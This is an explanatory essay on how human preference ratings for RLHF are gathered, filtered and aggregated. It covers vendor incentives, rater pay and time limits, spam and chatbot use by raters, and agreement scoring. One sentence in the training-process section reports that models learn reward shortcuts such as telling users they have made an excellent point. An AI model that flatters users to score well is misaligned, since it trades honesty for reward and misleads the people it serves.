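# How the interests of those who collect human ratings shape what AI models are trained toward

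## How human judgments become a training target

Companies train AI language models in stages. First, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular habit of answering questions well. In a later stage, people read the model's answers and record which ones they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Feeding the machine*, an account of the training-data industry, Dzieza and Field (2025) credit RLHF with giving ChatGPT its humanlike fluency.

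A rater is anyone who judges model outputs, whether for pay, as a volunteer or as an ordinary user. A lab is a company that trains models. An aggregator is an organisation that collects ratings, discards some and combines the rest. Labs usually get ratings through an aggregator, though a lab can also collect and combine them itself. Aggregators have commercial goals, such as fast delivery and repeat customers, and pursuing them can move a model's training away from what the raters believed. Other gaps between raters and models have more innocent causes, such as honest disagreement and ordinary taste. Telling the causes apart requires knowing what happens to a single judgment before it is used in training.

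### One comparison, from the rater to the model

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure medicine. The model writes two answers. Answer A is three sentences long, warns that ibuprofen can weaken some blood pressure drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B fills half a page, has a warm tone and neat headings, and assures the reader that the combination is harmless, which is wrong for many patients. A rater reads both in a web form and clicks on one.

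*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the record of each comparison as four items: the prompt, the two responses, and a label that is 1 or 0 depending on which response the rater chose. Labs train on millions of these records, known collectively as preference data.

Someone, often a vendor (a company that supplies raters or labelled data), checks the work before the record reaches the lab. In one common check, the buyer mixes gold questions, whose answers it has fixed in advance, into the rater's ordinary work. Another check is inter-rater agreement, or how often raters give the same answer to the same item, which the industry widely treats as a measure of quality. Experts may also re-inspect a sample, which Liu and colleagues describe as the check the industry currently mainly relies on. If the work falls short, the vendor can send it back for a second round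 or filter it out.

The lab now has a practical problem. Training will produce far more answers than people could ever read, so the lab needs a stand-in for the rater. It builds a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

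Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. If raters choose A over B 70 percent of the time, then exp(−(r_A − r_B)) must equal 1/0.7 − 1, or about 0.43, and the gap is the negative logarithm of that number, about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90 percent win rate gives about 2.2. Gaps also add up. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats a third answer, C, equally often, then A's score is about 1.7 points higher than C's. The formula therefore predicts that A will beat C 84 percent of the time, even if no rater has compared them.

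To train the reward model, the lab takes each record and computes the probability that the model's current scores assign to the rater's choice. It then adjusts the model to raise that probability. Over many records, the reward model learns which features tend to go with being chosen. These include accuracy if raters checked for it, and length and warmth if raters favoured them. Dzieza and Field report that models readily learn shortcuts such as telling users they have made an excellent point.

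In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times without anyone reading the answers. Labs commonly subtract a penalty when the language model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, but it relies just as heavily on the raters' choices.

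### Belief, report, aggregate and target

Describing this whole process as teaching a model "what people prefer" treats four things that can differ as one.

A rater's belief is what they think on reflection, and their report is what they enter in the form. The aggregator checks many reports, drops some, and weights and averages the rest to produce the aggregate. The target is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase, which in the simplest case is the reward model's score.

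Suppose a nurse is rating the two ibuprofen answers. She would prefer A if she thought about it, but she has ninety seconds and B looks thorough, so she clicks B, and her report no longer matches her belief. A colleague clicks A, but the vendor removs that click because two other raters chose B, so the aggregate no longer matches the reports. The lab might then blend the reward model's score with a second score that predicts which answers users will give a thumbs-up, and the target would no longer match the aggregate. Each step looks small and has a sensible reason.

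Calling any of these gaps an error requires a truth to measure against, which can be one of two things. It can be a fact about the answer, such as whether ibuprofen interferes with a given drug. It can also be the rater's considered judgment, which is the only truth available when the question is which of two condolence letters reads better. Liu and colleagues write that preference tasks typically have no "true label" because different raters may legitimately hold different preferences. They aim to recover the share of the whole population that would prefer one response to the other, and they treat each rater's label as one random draw from that population.

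The same click can be judged differently under the two meanings. A rater who sincerely believes that ibuprofen is harmless and picks B has made a factual mistake but reported their view honestly. A rater who prefers the less popular condolence letter has made no mistake, but a check based on agreement between raters would still count the choice against them. Many real comparisons involve both fact and taste, as when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, and some raters have no settled view to record.

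The balance between the two meanings has probably shifted. Code either runs or fails, as Dzieza and Field point out, so a lab can train on the result without asking anyone's opinion, but there is no universal test for a good legal brief. The more labs automate the checkable cases, the more human rating concentrates on work that can only be assessed by considered judgment.

Bradley-Terry scores also don't distinguish mild agreement among raters from strong disagreement. If A beats B 70 percent of the time, every rater might lean mildly towards A and choose it seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten might firmly prefer A while the other three firmly prefer B. A's score is 0.85 higher than B's in both cases.

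### Three sources of error

Three things separate the target from the raters' beliefs: random noise, the raters' own incentives, and the aggregator's incentives. Collecting more data corrects only the random noise. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of raters would on reflection prefer the accurate answer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in its favour.

Random noise covers slips and lapses that favour neither answer. Liu and colleagues model it by assuming that a rater either treats an item carefully, and then chooses according to the true preference probability p, or does not, and then flips a coin. If c is the share of careful work, the share of reports favouring A is

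c × p + (1 − c) × ½

If a quarter of the reports are coin flips, A's share falls from 60 to 57.5 percent and the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.30, but A still wins. With 100 reports, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so B might come out ahead by chance. With 10,000 reports, the standard error is half a point, and that becomes very unlikely. More reports don't restore the original gap, but if carelessness is equally common everywhere, it shrinks all the gaps without changing the order of the answers. Noise on this scale is realistic, as Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put it above 20 percent in many preference datasets.

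The raters' own incentives produce systematic errors. Suppose the same quarter of raters are in a hurry and, instead of flipping a coin, choose the longer answer, because length looks like quality and nobody will question the choice. If B is longer, A's share falls to 0.75 × 60, or 45 percent, and B wins. A hundred reports would leave the lab in some doubt about that result, but ten thousand would make it almost certain of the wrong order. The coin-flip assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but a person saving effort is more likely to follow a rule of thumb that consistently favors one kind of answer.

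An aggregator can shift the result even when every rater is careful and honest. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters favour A and 40 favour B, and the vendor drops the 30 slowest to meet a deadline. Raters who check a drug interaction take longer, so suppose also that 25 of those 30 had chosen A. The remaining raters are split 35 to 35, which makes the score gap zero. With ten times as many raters and the same rule, the result would still be a tie.

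Statisticians express the general point by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of reports. Averaging reduces independent errors because some push up while others push down, which is why their term is divided by n. Errors with a common cause push the same way and end up in the bias term, which doesn't contain n. For the hurried raters, the bias is 15 percentage points, and the two terms are already equal at eleven reports. Paying for more reports beyond that mostly gives a lab a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

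Averaging would also fail to remove a factual mistake that most raters share. If most people wrongly believed that ibuprofen was harmless, more honest ratings would not correct the reward model, and nobody's incentives would be to blame. Fixing this gap between belief and fact requires better-informed raters, a different remedy from the one needed for gaps between what raters believe and what the model is trained toward.

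The headings also overlap in practice, because the aggregator usually sets the deadline and pay rule that the hurried rater responds to.

### The aggregators and their market in 2026

Three kinds of organisation aggregate human judgments. Vendors recruit raters and sell their work to labs. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake are among the largest, and each needs labs to keep ordering. Platforms gather judgments from the public. The best known is Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers and sells evaluations based on those votes. It competes with the vendors "for the same dollar", its chief executive says in The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The third kind is the labs themselves, which decide which purchased ratings to keep and how to weight them. They also collect feedback from their own products, where they want users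 to pay and return.

Nobody knows precisely how much money is involved. Slator's *Data-for-AI Report* estimates the market at about $9.3 billion in 2026, a figure Slator calls indicative. It covers everything that AI developers and other organisations buy from outside suppliers, including licensed datasets and software platforms. Dzieza and Field warn that no good statistics exist, but pass on rough estimates from investors and insiders that the labs spent more than $10 billion on data in 2025. The labs' spending in 2025 should not exceed the whole market in 2026, so at least one of the two numbers is off. Together they support only a rough figure of around $10 billion a year, and neither separates out human ratings.

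Figures for individual companies are firmer, and they show how fast the business is growing. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale. Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion by April, according to The Next Web. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to its chief executive, cited in Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Not all of this money pays for people to choose between two answers. Labs now also order large numbers of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response, although Surge's chief executive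 told Dzieza and Field that demand for the older kinds of data is still rising too.

A few buyers dominate the market. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Such dependence can hurt a vendor. Appen, an Australian company, once drew 80 percent of its revenue from five technology companies, and its market value has fallen 97 percent since August 2020. Buyers can also leave suddenly, as rival labs did when Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025. They no longer trusted Scale to be neutral, though some later came back.

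Customers this powerful presumably keep vendors honest to some extent, but a lab can only punish what it can detect. Liu and colleagues point out that the finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy guide to any one rater's effort, because training mixes the work of many raters and labs judge the result on dozens of measures. A vendor that fears losing a large customer therefore has good reason to do well on what the customer can see quickly, such as delivery dates and agreement figures. It is much harder for the customer to see whether the ratings match what the raters believed.

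Most of the money passes through the vendor to the raters. Mercor's network includes more than five million experts, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Far fewer work on a given day. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million daily, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds of revenue and Mercor's gross margin at 33 percent in the second quarter. The company expects that margin to reach 56 percent by 2030, which would require the contractors' share to drop below half. Mercor would have to either pay less for the same work or sell more products that take less of the contractors' time.

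## Pay, deadlines and unseen effort

When a rater finishes a comparison, the vendor receives the rater's choice and a record of how long it took. The vendor can't tell from these whether the rater looked up a drug interaction, for example, or guessed. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work whose value depends on effort the principal cannot observe. The rater does all the work of careful checking, while the benefit goes to the vendor, the lab and eventually the user. The usual remedy is to tie pay to something the principal can observe, and speed is the easiest thing to observe in rating work.

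Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this remedy can backfire when a job has several parts. In the main version of their model, effort costs the agent the same whichever part it goes to, so the agent puts it where it pays best. Adapted to a rater, the wage might be

wage = b + s × (tasks finished) + k × (facts checked)

where b is a fixed sum and s and k are rates of pay. If the vendor has no way to count the facts checked, k is zero, and any positive s draws attention away from checking. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, with s also at zero, even though speed is easy to measure and raters would respond to the money. More generally, the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the incentives should be for other duties that compete with it for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils'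 test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and writing.

Fixed wages have drawbacks too. Raters paid this way check facts only if they are willing to do so without a reward, and they have no reason to hurry. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) let data-entry workers choose between a piece rate and a fixed wage whose level varied at random. He found that the fixed wage attracted less productive workers (adverse selection) and that people worked less hard once their pay no longer depended on output (moral hazard).

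Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested redesigning the job so that one person does the parts that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A vendor could pay some raters per comparison for judging tone and pay others by the hour to check facts. Their theory also predicts that employers will tie pay more closely to performance for people who work from home, because employers cannot easily stop them from doing other things. Most raters work from home, so vendors' reliance on piece rates and timers fits this prediction.

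### The price of skimming

Suppose a vendor pays $4 per comparison. A careful rater takes 20 minutes, completes three an hour and earns $12. A rater who skims takes 8 minutes, completes seven and a half an hour and earns $30. The vendor audits a share q of the tasks and charges a penalty F whenever it catches someone skimming. The two ways of working pay equally well when

7.5 × (4 − q × F) = 12

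which gives q × F = $2.40. Skimming pays unless the audit probability times the penalty exceeds that amount. With a 5 percent audit rate, the penalty has to be more than $48, or twelve tasks' pay. If the vendor can only refuse to pay for the audited task, the penalty is $4 and it would have to audit 60 percent of the work.

That calculation assumes that audits always distinguish skimmed work from careful work. Suppose instead that careful work fails 10 percent of audits, because reasonable people disagree with the auditor, and that skimmed work fails 40 percent. The penalty needed at a 5 percent audit rate rises to about $133. Careful raters would then lose about $2 of their $12 an hour to undeserved penalties, and some would presumably leave for other work.

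A rater whose account is suspended can lose far more than $133, so a vendor can deter skimming without fines. The threat of suspension works only if the vendor catches enough skimmers and can keep them from opening new accounts.

### How much an audit reveals

Liu and colleagues model this bargain formally. The rater chooses c, the share of items to treat with care, and each further increase in c takes at least as much effort as the last. The company cannot observe c, so it inspects n of the rater's items, each of which passes or fails, and pays according to the results. They define the loss from imperfect monitoring as the difference between the company's gain under this arrangement and its gain in an ideal case where it could observe c directly and pay for exactly the level it wanted.

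They consider two simple kinds of contract. A binary contract pays a base salary plus a bonus if the inspected items meet a test, such as at least 90 of 100 passing. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share that pass. As n grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

Raising the number of inspected items from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the linear contract's loss to a quarter, but the binary contract's loss only to about 44 percent. Cutting the loss to a tenth would take 1,000 inspections under the linear contract and about 5,400 under the binary one. These figures describe how quickly each loss falls once the number of inspected items is large, so they don't establish which contract is better for a small audit, though the linear contract's loss also fell faster in the paper's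 simulations.

The difference arises because the binary contract exposes raters to more risk. One unlucky item can cost a careful rater the entire bonus, so raters who dislike risk demand higher pay to accept the job. The same item changes pay only slightly under the linear contract, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If raters cared only about average pay, a suitable linear contract would have no loss, however few items the company inspected. But people who need this income to pay rent probably care about the risk too.

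Comparing raters' preferences with an expert's also reveals little about how carefully the raters worked. If 75 percent of people, experts included, would choose the same answer from a pair, a careful rater agrees with the expert only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items would agree 60 percent of the time. That is 2.5 points below the careful rater, a smaller difference than the roughly five points by which chance alone typically moves the figure when 100 items are inspected.

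Liu and colleagues examined four real preference datasets and calculated that, on three of them, even an ideal test would require inspecting 100 to 500 items per rater. For a rater who labels 1,000 items a week, a weekly audit would mean redoing a large part of the work. They point out that a company able to afford so many expert hours could have the experts do the rating instead.

Their alternative is to show raters some items twice and check whether they give the same answer. If careful raters repeat their answer 99 percent of the time and those who choose at random do so 50 percent of the time, each repeated item provides roughly 65 times as much information about effort as an expert check in the 75 percent example. The method depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and pass the check.

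### From the lab down to the rater

The lab usually has no contract with the rater. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Google's AI products, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing subcontractors, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. GlobalLogic is one of several suppliers, and The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Each company in such a chain is both an agent of the company above it and a principal to the one below.

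Suppose a lab pays a vendor $10 for each label that passes inspection. Careful labels cost the vendor $6 each and pass 98 percent of the time, while hurried labels cost $4 and pass 95 percent. On average, the vendor makes $3.80 on each careful label and $5.50 on each hurried one. Hurrying is more profitable unless the lab rejects more than 22 percent of the hurried labels. The vendor earns the most by spending only enough to pass inspection, because care that the inspection can't detect adds cost but no revenue.

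Mercor, the vendor, describes the same problem in its advice to buyers. When labs pay a fixed price per task, it warns, vendors look for the cheapest labour, do "the bare minimum review" and keep their methods secret. Raters rush and skip hard tasks. Skipping hard tasks distorts the data even if every submitted rating is careful, because difficult prompts end up underrepresented. Mercor recommends hourly pay, with a fixed percentage for the vendor. It sells that arrangement, so the advice is also advertising, but it concedes that hourly raters have less reason to be efficient and that vendors may recommend more expensive people than the job needs.

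Hourly pay also loses much of its advantage if the vendor limits the paid time per task. A rater for the vendor Telus told the union's researchers that reviewing a video for ten minutes earned only five minutes' pay, because that was the task's estimated time. Such a rater has a nominal hourly wage but in practice earns a fixed amount per task. At $14 an hour, the five-minute task pays $1.17 however long it takes, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7 an hour.

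Competition between vendors adds to the pressure on raters. A worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, recalled a manager warning raters, "better get your times down or you won't have a job," because the company had not yet secured the project. Speed was part of the vendor's bid, so the raters had to work faster.

### Time limits in practice

In September 2025, the Guardian published interviews by Varsha Bansal with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025), a post by a sociologist quoted in the article, reproduces it in full. One rater said her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months after she started. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, and she came to doubt the quality of her work. At GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour for general raters,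 such a cut reduces the labour cost of a task from $8 to $4.

Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said managers first told her that quality mattered more than quantity, then criticised her for spending an hour on a task. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" without worrying about what she was putting out. Her work included entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject in which she had no expertise. Google had let raters skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge, but in December 2024 it told contractors working on its Gemini chatbot to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

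Even earlier, Google had set a low standard for some checks in its guidelines for raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Raters were to judge some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, under instructions that said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* notes that one training example concerned the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

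The raters in these accounts say they wanted to take more care but were directed to take less, by managers or in their instructions. This differs from the textbook case, in which the agent secretly skimps on care that the principal wants. More audits of individual raters would not fix the problem, because the raters were doing what the companies above them asked. The lab would need to pay for more time, or make sure that the vendor passed the time on to raters.

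GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that the ratings are one of many data points for measuring how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, Google was not training a reward model directly on these ratings, and hurried work would affect its models less than the workers feared. But a company can also use ratings to choose which version of a model to release, so they can affect what users get even if no model is trained on them. One rater said that they had no idea how Google used their work.

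Ten people are a tiny part of a workforce that once included almost 2,000 of GlobalLogic's better-paid "super raters" alone, and unhappy workers are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. The union's larger survey collected answers from 160 US data workers at 28 vendors between April and July 2025, and the researchers interviewed 15 of them at length. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had estimated task times, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60 percent at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time, and 33 percent did so frequently every week. Only 14 percent found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

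The survey supports the claim that time pressure is common across vendors, but its percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reached people with grievances and union contacts more easily than others. They also told respondents in the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that one purpose was to help worker organisations build power. Many respondents had jobs other than comparing chatbot answers, including content moderation and rating search results. The survey measures how rushed people felt, but nobody checked their labels, so it can't show how many ratings were wrong as a result.

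About 31 percent of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88 percent of those were not paid while suspended, so some penalties are well above the $48 in the earlier arithmetic. But workers often said they never learned what they had done wrong. A penalty that seems random does little to encourage care, since a rater cannot avoid it by working more carefully.

### Spam and chatbots

In the Scale AI case, the workers were the ones accused of cheating. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into...* summarises Inc. magazine's findings about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to have qualified specialists train Google's AI. According to internal documents Inc. obtained, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. Former contractors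 said that many spammers were paid anyway, that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that some people who were caught returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. One former manager recalled the department that assigned workers adding 800 spammers to a single team.

Scale replied that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards for finding and removing spam before it reached customers. The two accounts may be compatible, since Scale could have found a great deal of spam, as its internal memos suggest, and still have missed some. The reporting does not give the most important figure, which is the share of spam in the data that Google received. Neither side's description can replace that figure, because former contractors may resent Scale and Scale has an interest in reassuring its customers.

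The case shows that weak hiring checks undermine bans. If a banned rater can return the next day under a new name, the ban costs them about one day's pay. A vendor short of workers also has a motive to keep those checks loose. Scale needed enough contributors to serve a very large client, and a former contributor said the company "just hired everybody who could breathe".

Chatbots have made cheating easier still. In the $4 example, a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict might need only two minutes per task, which comes to 30 tasks and $120 an hour. To make careful work equally attractive, the expected penalty has to rise from $2.40 to $3.60 per task. At a 5 percent audit rate, that means a penalty of $72 for each task caught. Cheaters are also less likely to be caught, because a good chatbot will often reach the same verdict as a careful person and so can pass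 gold questions that someone guessing at random would fail.

Landymore reports that Scale's supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. When a rater only clicks on A or B, the tool has no text to analyse, and the vendor has to rely on indirect clues such as timing. The Scale documents concern written explanations and other contributions, so they establish that some contributors passed off chatbot output as their own work, but not how often raters use chatbots to choose between answers.

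A lab that pays for human ratings wants to know what people think. When raters submit a chatbot's ratings instead, the lab gets something it could have bought directly for far less, even though those ratings may be more accurate than those of a tired person with eight minutes to spare. If many raters use the same chatbot, its quirks cause the same errors across their ratings, and collecting more of these ratings cannot average the errors out.

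### What higher pay buys

Paying raters more may not stop them from skimming, even if they skim because careful work pays badly. In 2009, Mason and Watts studied the effect of pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate left them no more motivated than the others. The form of payment did matter, as paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

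*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reported a similar pattern for bonuses. The size of the bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, but workers seemed to judge a bonus against the one they had just received. When they did two tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller.

Later experiments found more benefit from extra pay. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base of 50 cents to find spelling mistakes in an article where they had planted 20. Workers who received an extra dollar regardless of performance found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who received no bonus. Workers did equally well when they could earn the dollar only by finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes others had found,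 and this cost an average of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus made little or no difference.

Another part of the experiment helps explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Some workers learned that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic payment. Among those offered no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of mistakes they found by 1.5. Workers evidently put in effort partly because they feared having their work rejected, and when they don't know how much is enough, a larger payment gives them more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier tasks either were so easy that people did well even for low pay or came with instructions that specified the standard to meet.

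Extra pay also did little to improve work on some tasks. Bonuses had little effect on reading handwriting, where workers already got about 95 percent of the words right, and none on transcribing heavily accented speech, where they got only about 75 percent. Spending longer on the recordings did not improve the transcripts, so extra effort could achieve little. Fact-checking a drug answer is probably more like proofreading, since an extra ten minutes of searching can uncover an error. Judging a chemotherapy plan without medical training is closer to transcribing an unfamiliar accent, and a higher wage would not have given Jackson-Artis the knowledge she lacked.

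*Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence against the multitask theory in this setting. The researchers recruited 2,700 people to type fragments of an old Latin text for ten minutes. Everyone received $2, and some also received one or five cents per fragment, whether or not it was accurate. The piece rates made people type considerably more, with no loss of accuracy. Extra tests suggested fear of punishment for poor work did not explain this, and the researchers think online workers may take some pride in doing a decent job.

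That result is a reason not to assume that piece rates always ruin quality. But the workers in this experiment had near-perfect approval records, the job lasted ten minutes, and typing a word correctly takes barely longer than typing it wrongly. Skipping a fact-check saves a rater much more time. Fest and colleagues cite a field study of Chinese factory workers that strongly supported the multitask theory, in which the researchers stressed that the employer could not observe quality. Rating is more like the factory work in that respect, because an employer can compare a transcript with the original but cannot tell a careless click from a careful one.

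Even when a bonus improves accuracy, it may be a poor use of money. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), 307 people labeled images for £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. The bonus improved accuracy by about 3 percent, while replacing vague rules with clear ones improved it by 14 percent. People with both the bonus and clear rules were the most accurate, at around 87 percent, but also the slowest, taking 32 percent longer per image than people with neither. A time limit based on the fastest group could have reduced the gain in accuracy.

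Ho and colleagues suggest a simple test of whether performance pay is worth trying. The buyer runs a small trial at a fixed wage and plots the time each worker spends against the quality of their work. If slower workers do better, a bonus may help. A lab can run this test with questions about ibuprofen, because a pharmacist can mark the answers, but it has no independent measure of quality when workers compare two condolence letters.

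## Scoring raters by agreement

Vendors can measure inter-rater agreement without known answers to check ratings against. Sending one item in ten to a second rater adds about a tenth to the bill, requires no expert, and produces a single percentage to show customers.

On factual questions with two possible answers, the percentage of items on which raters agree is some evidence of their accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of items (0.9² + 0.1²), while two who are each right 70 percent of the time agree on only 58 percent. But a buyer can't conclude from 82 percent agreement alone that the raters are usually right, because two independent raters who are each wrong 90 percent of the time would agree just as often, and raters who always pick the longer answer would agree on every item.

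On questions of taste, agreement measures only how similar people's tastes are. If the public splits 70 to 30 over which of two condolence letters is better, two honest raters chosen at random will agree 58 percent of the time. A vendor that reports this figure may look worse than a competitor whose raters have learned to give the expected answer.

### Why a rater might hide a minority view

Suppose a vendor pays a rater $1 whenever her choice matches that of another rater picked at random. She is 80 percent sure that answer B is better but, knowing the other raters' tastes, expects 65 percent of them to choose A. She would earn an average of 65 cents by choosing A and 35 cents by choosing B. She would earn more from A even if she were certain that B was better. A rater who gets no bonus for agreement has a similar motive if the vendor drops people with low agreement scores.

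The vendor could counter this by checking some items against a known answer. Suppose a share q of the items pays $1 for the right answer and the rest pay $1 for a match. Reporting B gains her 60 cents on average on a checked item and loses her 30 cents on an unchecked one, so honesty pays only if

0.60 × q > 0.30 × (1 − q)

which means checking more than a third of the items. If the vendor checks only 5 percent, a right answer on a checked item has to pay more than $9.50.

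The pressure to report the majority preference grows as more raters give in to it. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer letter A, 30 prefer letter B, and everyone roughly knows this. A rater who prefers B loses 40 cents by saying so. If half of the minority switch, the reports become 85 to 15, and each remaining dissenter loses 70 cents by reporting honestly. Once 24 of the 30 have switched, the reports are 94 to 6, and agreement between random pairs has risen from 58 to 89 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A reward model trained on these reports would learn a score gap of about 2.75 instead of 0.85, and would treat a preference held by seven people in ten as nearly universal.

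Correcting the figure for chance does not reveal the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If every item had this split and the vendor shuffled which answer appeared first, kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.77 as raters in the minority switched to the majority's answer. The vendor could then truthfully report a large improvement in agreement.

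This arithmetic shows why raters might be tempted to answer as they expect the majority to, but some will resist out of pride in their work or because they don't know what the others think. The temptation is strongest where the majority's taste is easy to guess.

### Consensus meetings

One GlobalLogic worker described a more direct way of producing agreement. She joined in spring 2024 and worked on five projects, including Gemini and AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries of search results. She told the Guardian that after she submitted her ratings, other raters received the same cases, and raters whose answers differed had to hold "consensus meetings". In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers."

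This testimony comes from one anonymous worker. It does not establish how often such meetings happened, how many ended that way, or whether the changed answers were worse than the originals.

Researchers acknowledged in the same article that discussion can also improve accuracy. If only one rater has looked up how ibuprofen interacts with blood pressure drugs, that rater can tell the other. A meeting can also reveal that two raters have read the guidelines differently. That would have helped here because, according to the same worker, the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. But people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the decision, according to the sociologist Casilli, and neither quality guarantees that they have the facts right.

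When two raters prefer different letters, a meeting can only erase the difference. A vendor could limit the damage by keeping both original ratings alongside the agreed one. If it passes on only the final ratings, the lab receives two matching labels and may count them as independent opinions, even though one person effectively supplied both.

### Paying for the forecast behind a report

Economists have tried to design payment rules under which people earn the most by answering honestly, even when nobody knows the right answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, the method that gave this field its name. In its example, buyers rate a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a buyer a good experience 85 percent of the time and a low-quality one 45 percent of the time, so 65 percent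 of all experiences are good.

A buyer who has a bad experience lowers her opinion of the product, but she still thinks the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of a good experience. If she were rewarded for matching the next buyer's report, she would say her own experience had been good.

Miller and colleagues pay her instead for the forecast that her report implies. The organiser knows all the probabilities above. It converts a report of "bad" into a forecast that the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of reporting "good", and a report of "good" into a forecast of 71 percent. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast assigned to whatever the next buyer actually reports. Her own estimate is 54 percent, so her expected scores are

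honest report, "bad": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report, "good": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Lying costs the buyer money because it commits her to a forecast she thinks is too optimistic. The scores are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to every payment, or scale up all the payments to raise the stakes, without changing which report is better. The buyer does not have to do this arithmetic if she trusts the organiser to do it properly.

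The method has two weaknesses for rating chatbots. The organiser needs to know the probabilities in advance, which is plausible for a product with a long sales history but much less so for two answers a model has just written. Honesty is also a buyer's best choice only if they expect the next buyer to be honest. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and one payment rule can have several. Buyers could all earn more by agreeing to report "good" whatever they thought of the product. Each would then score ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest.

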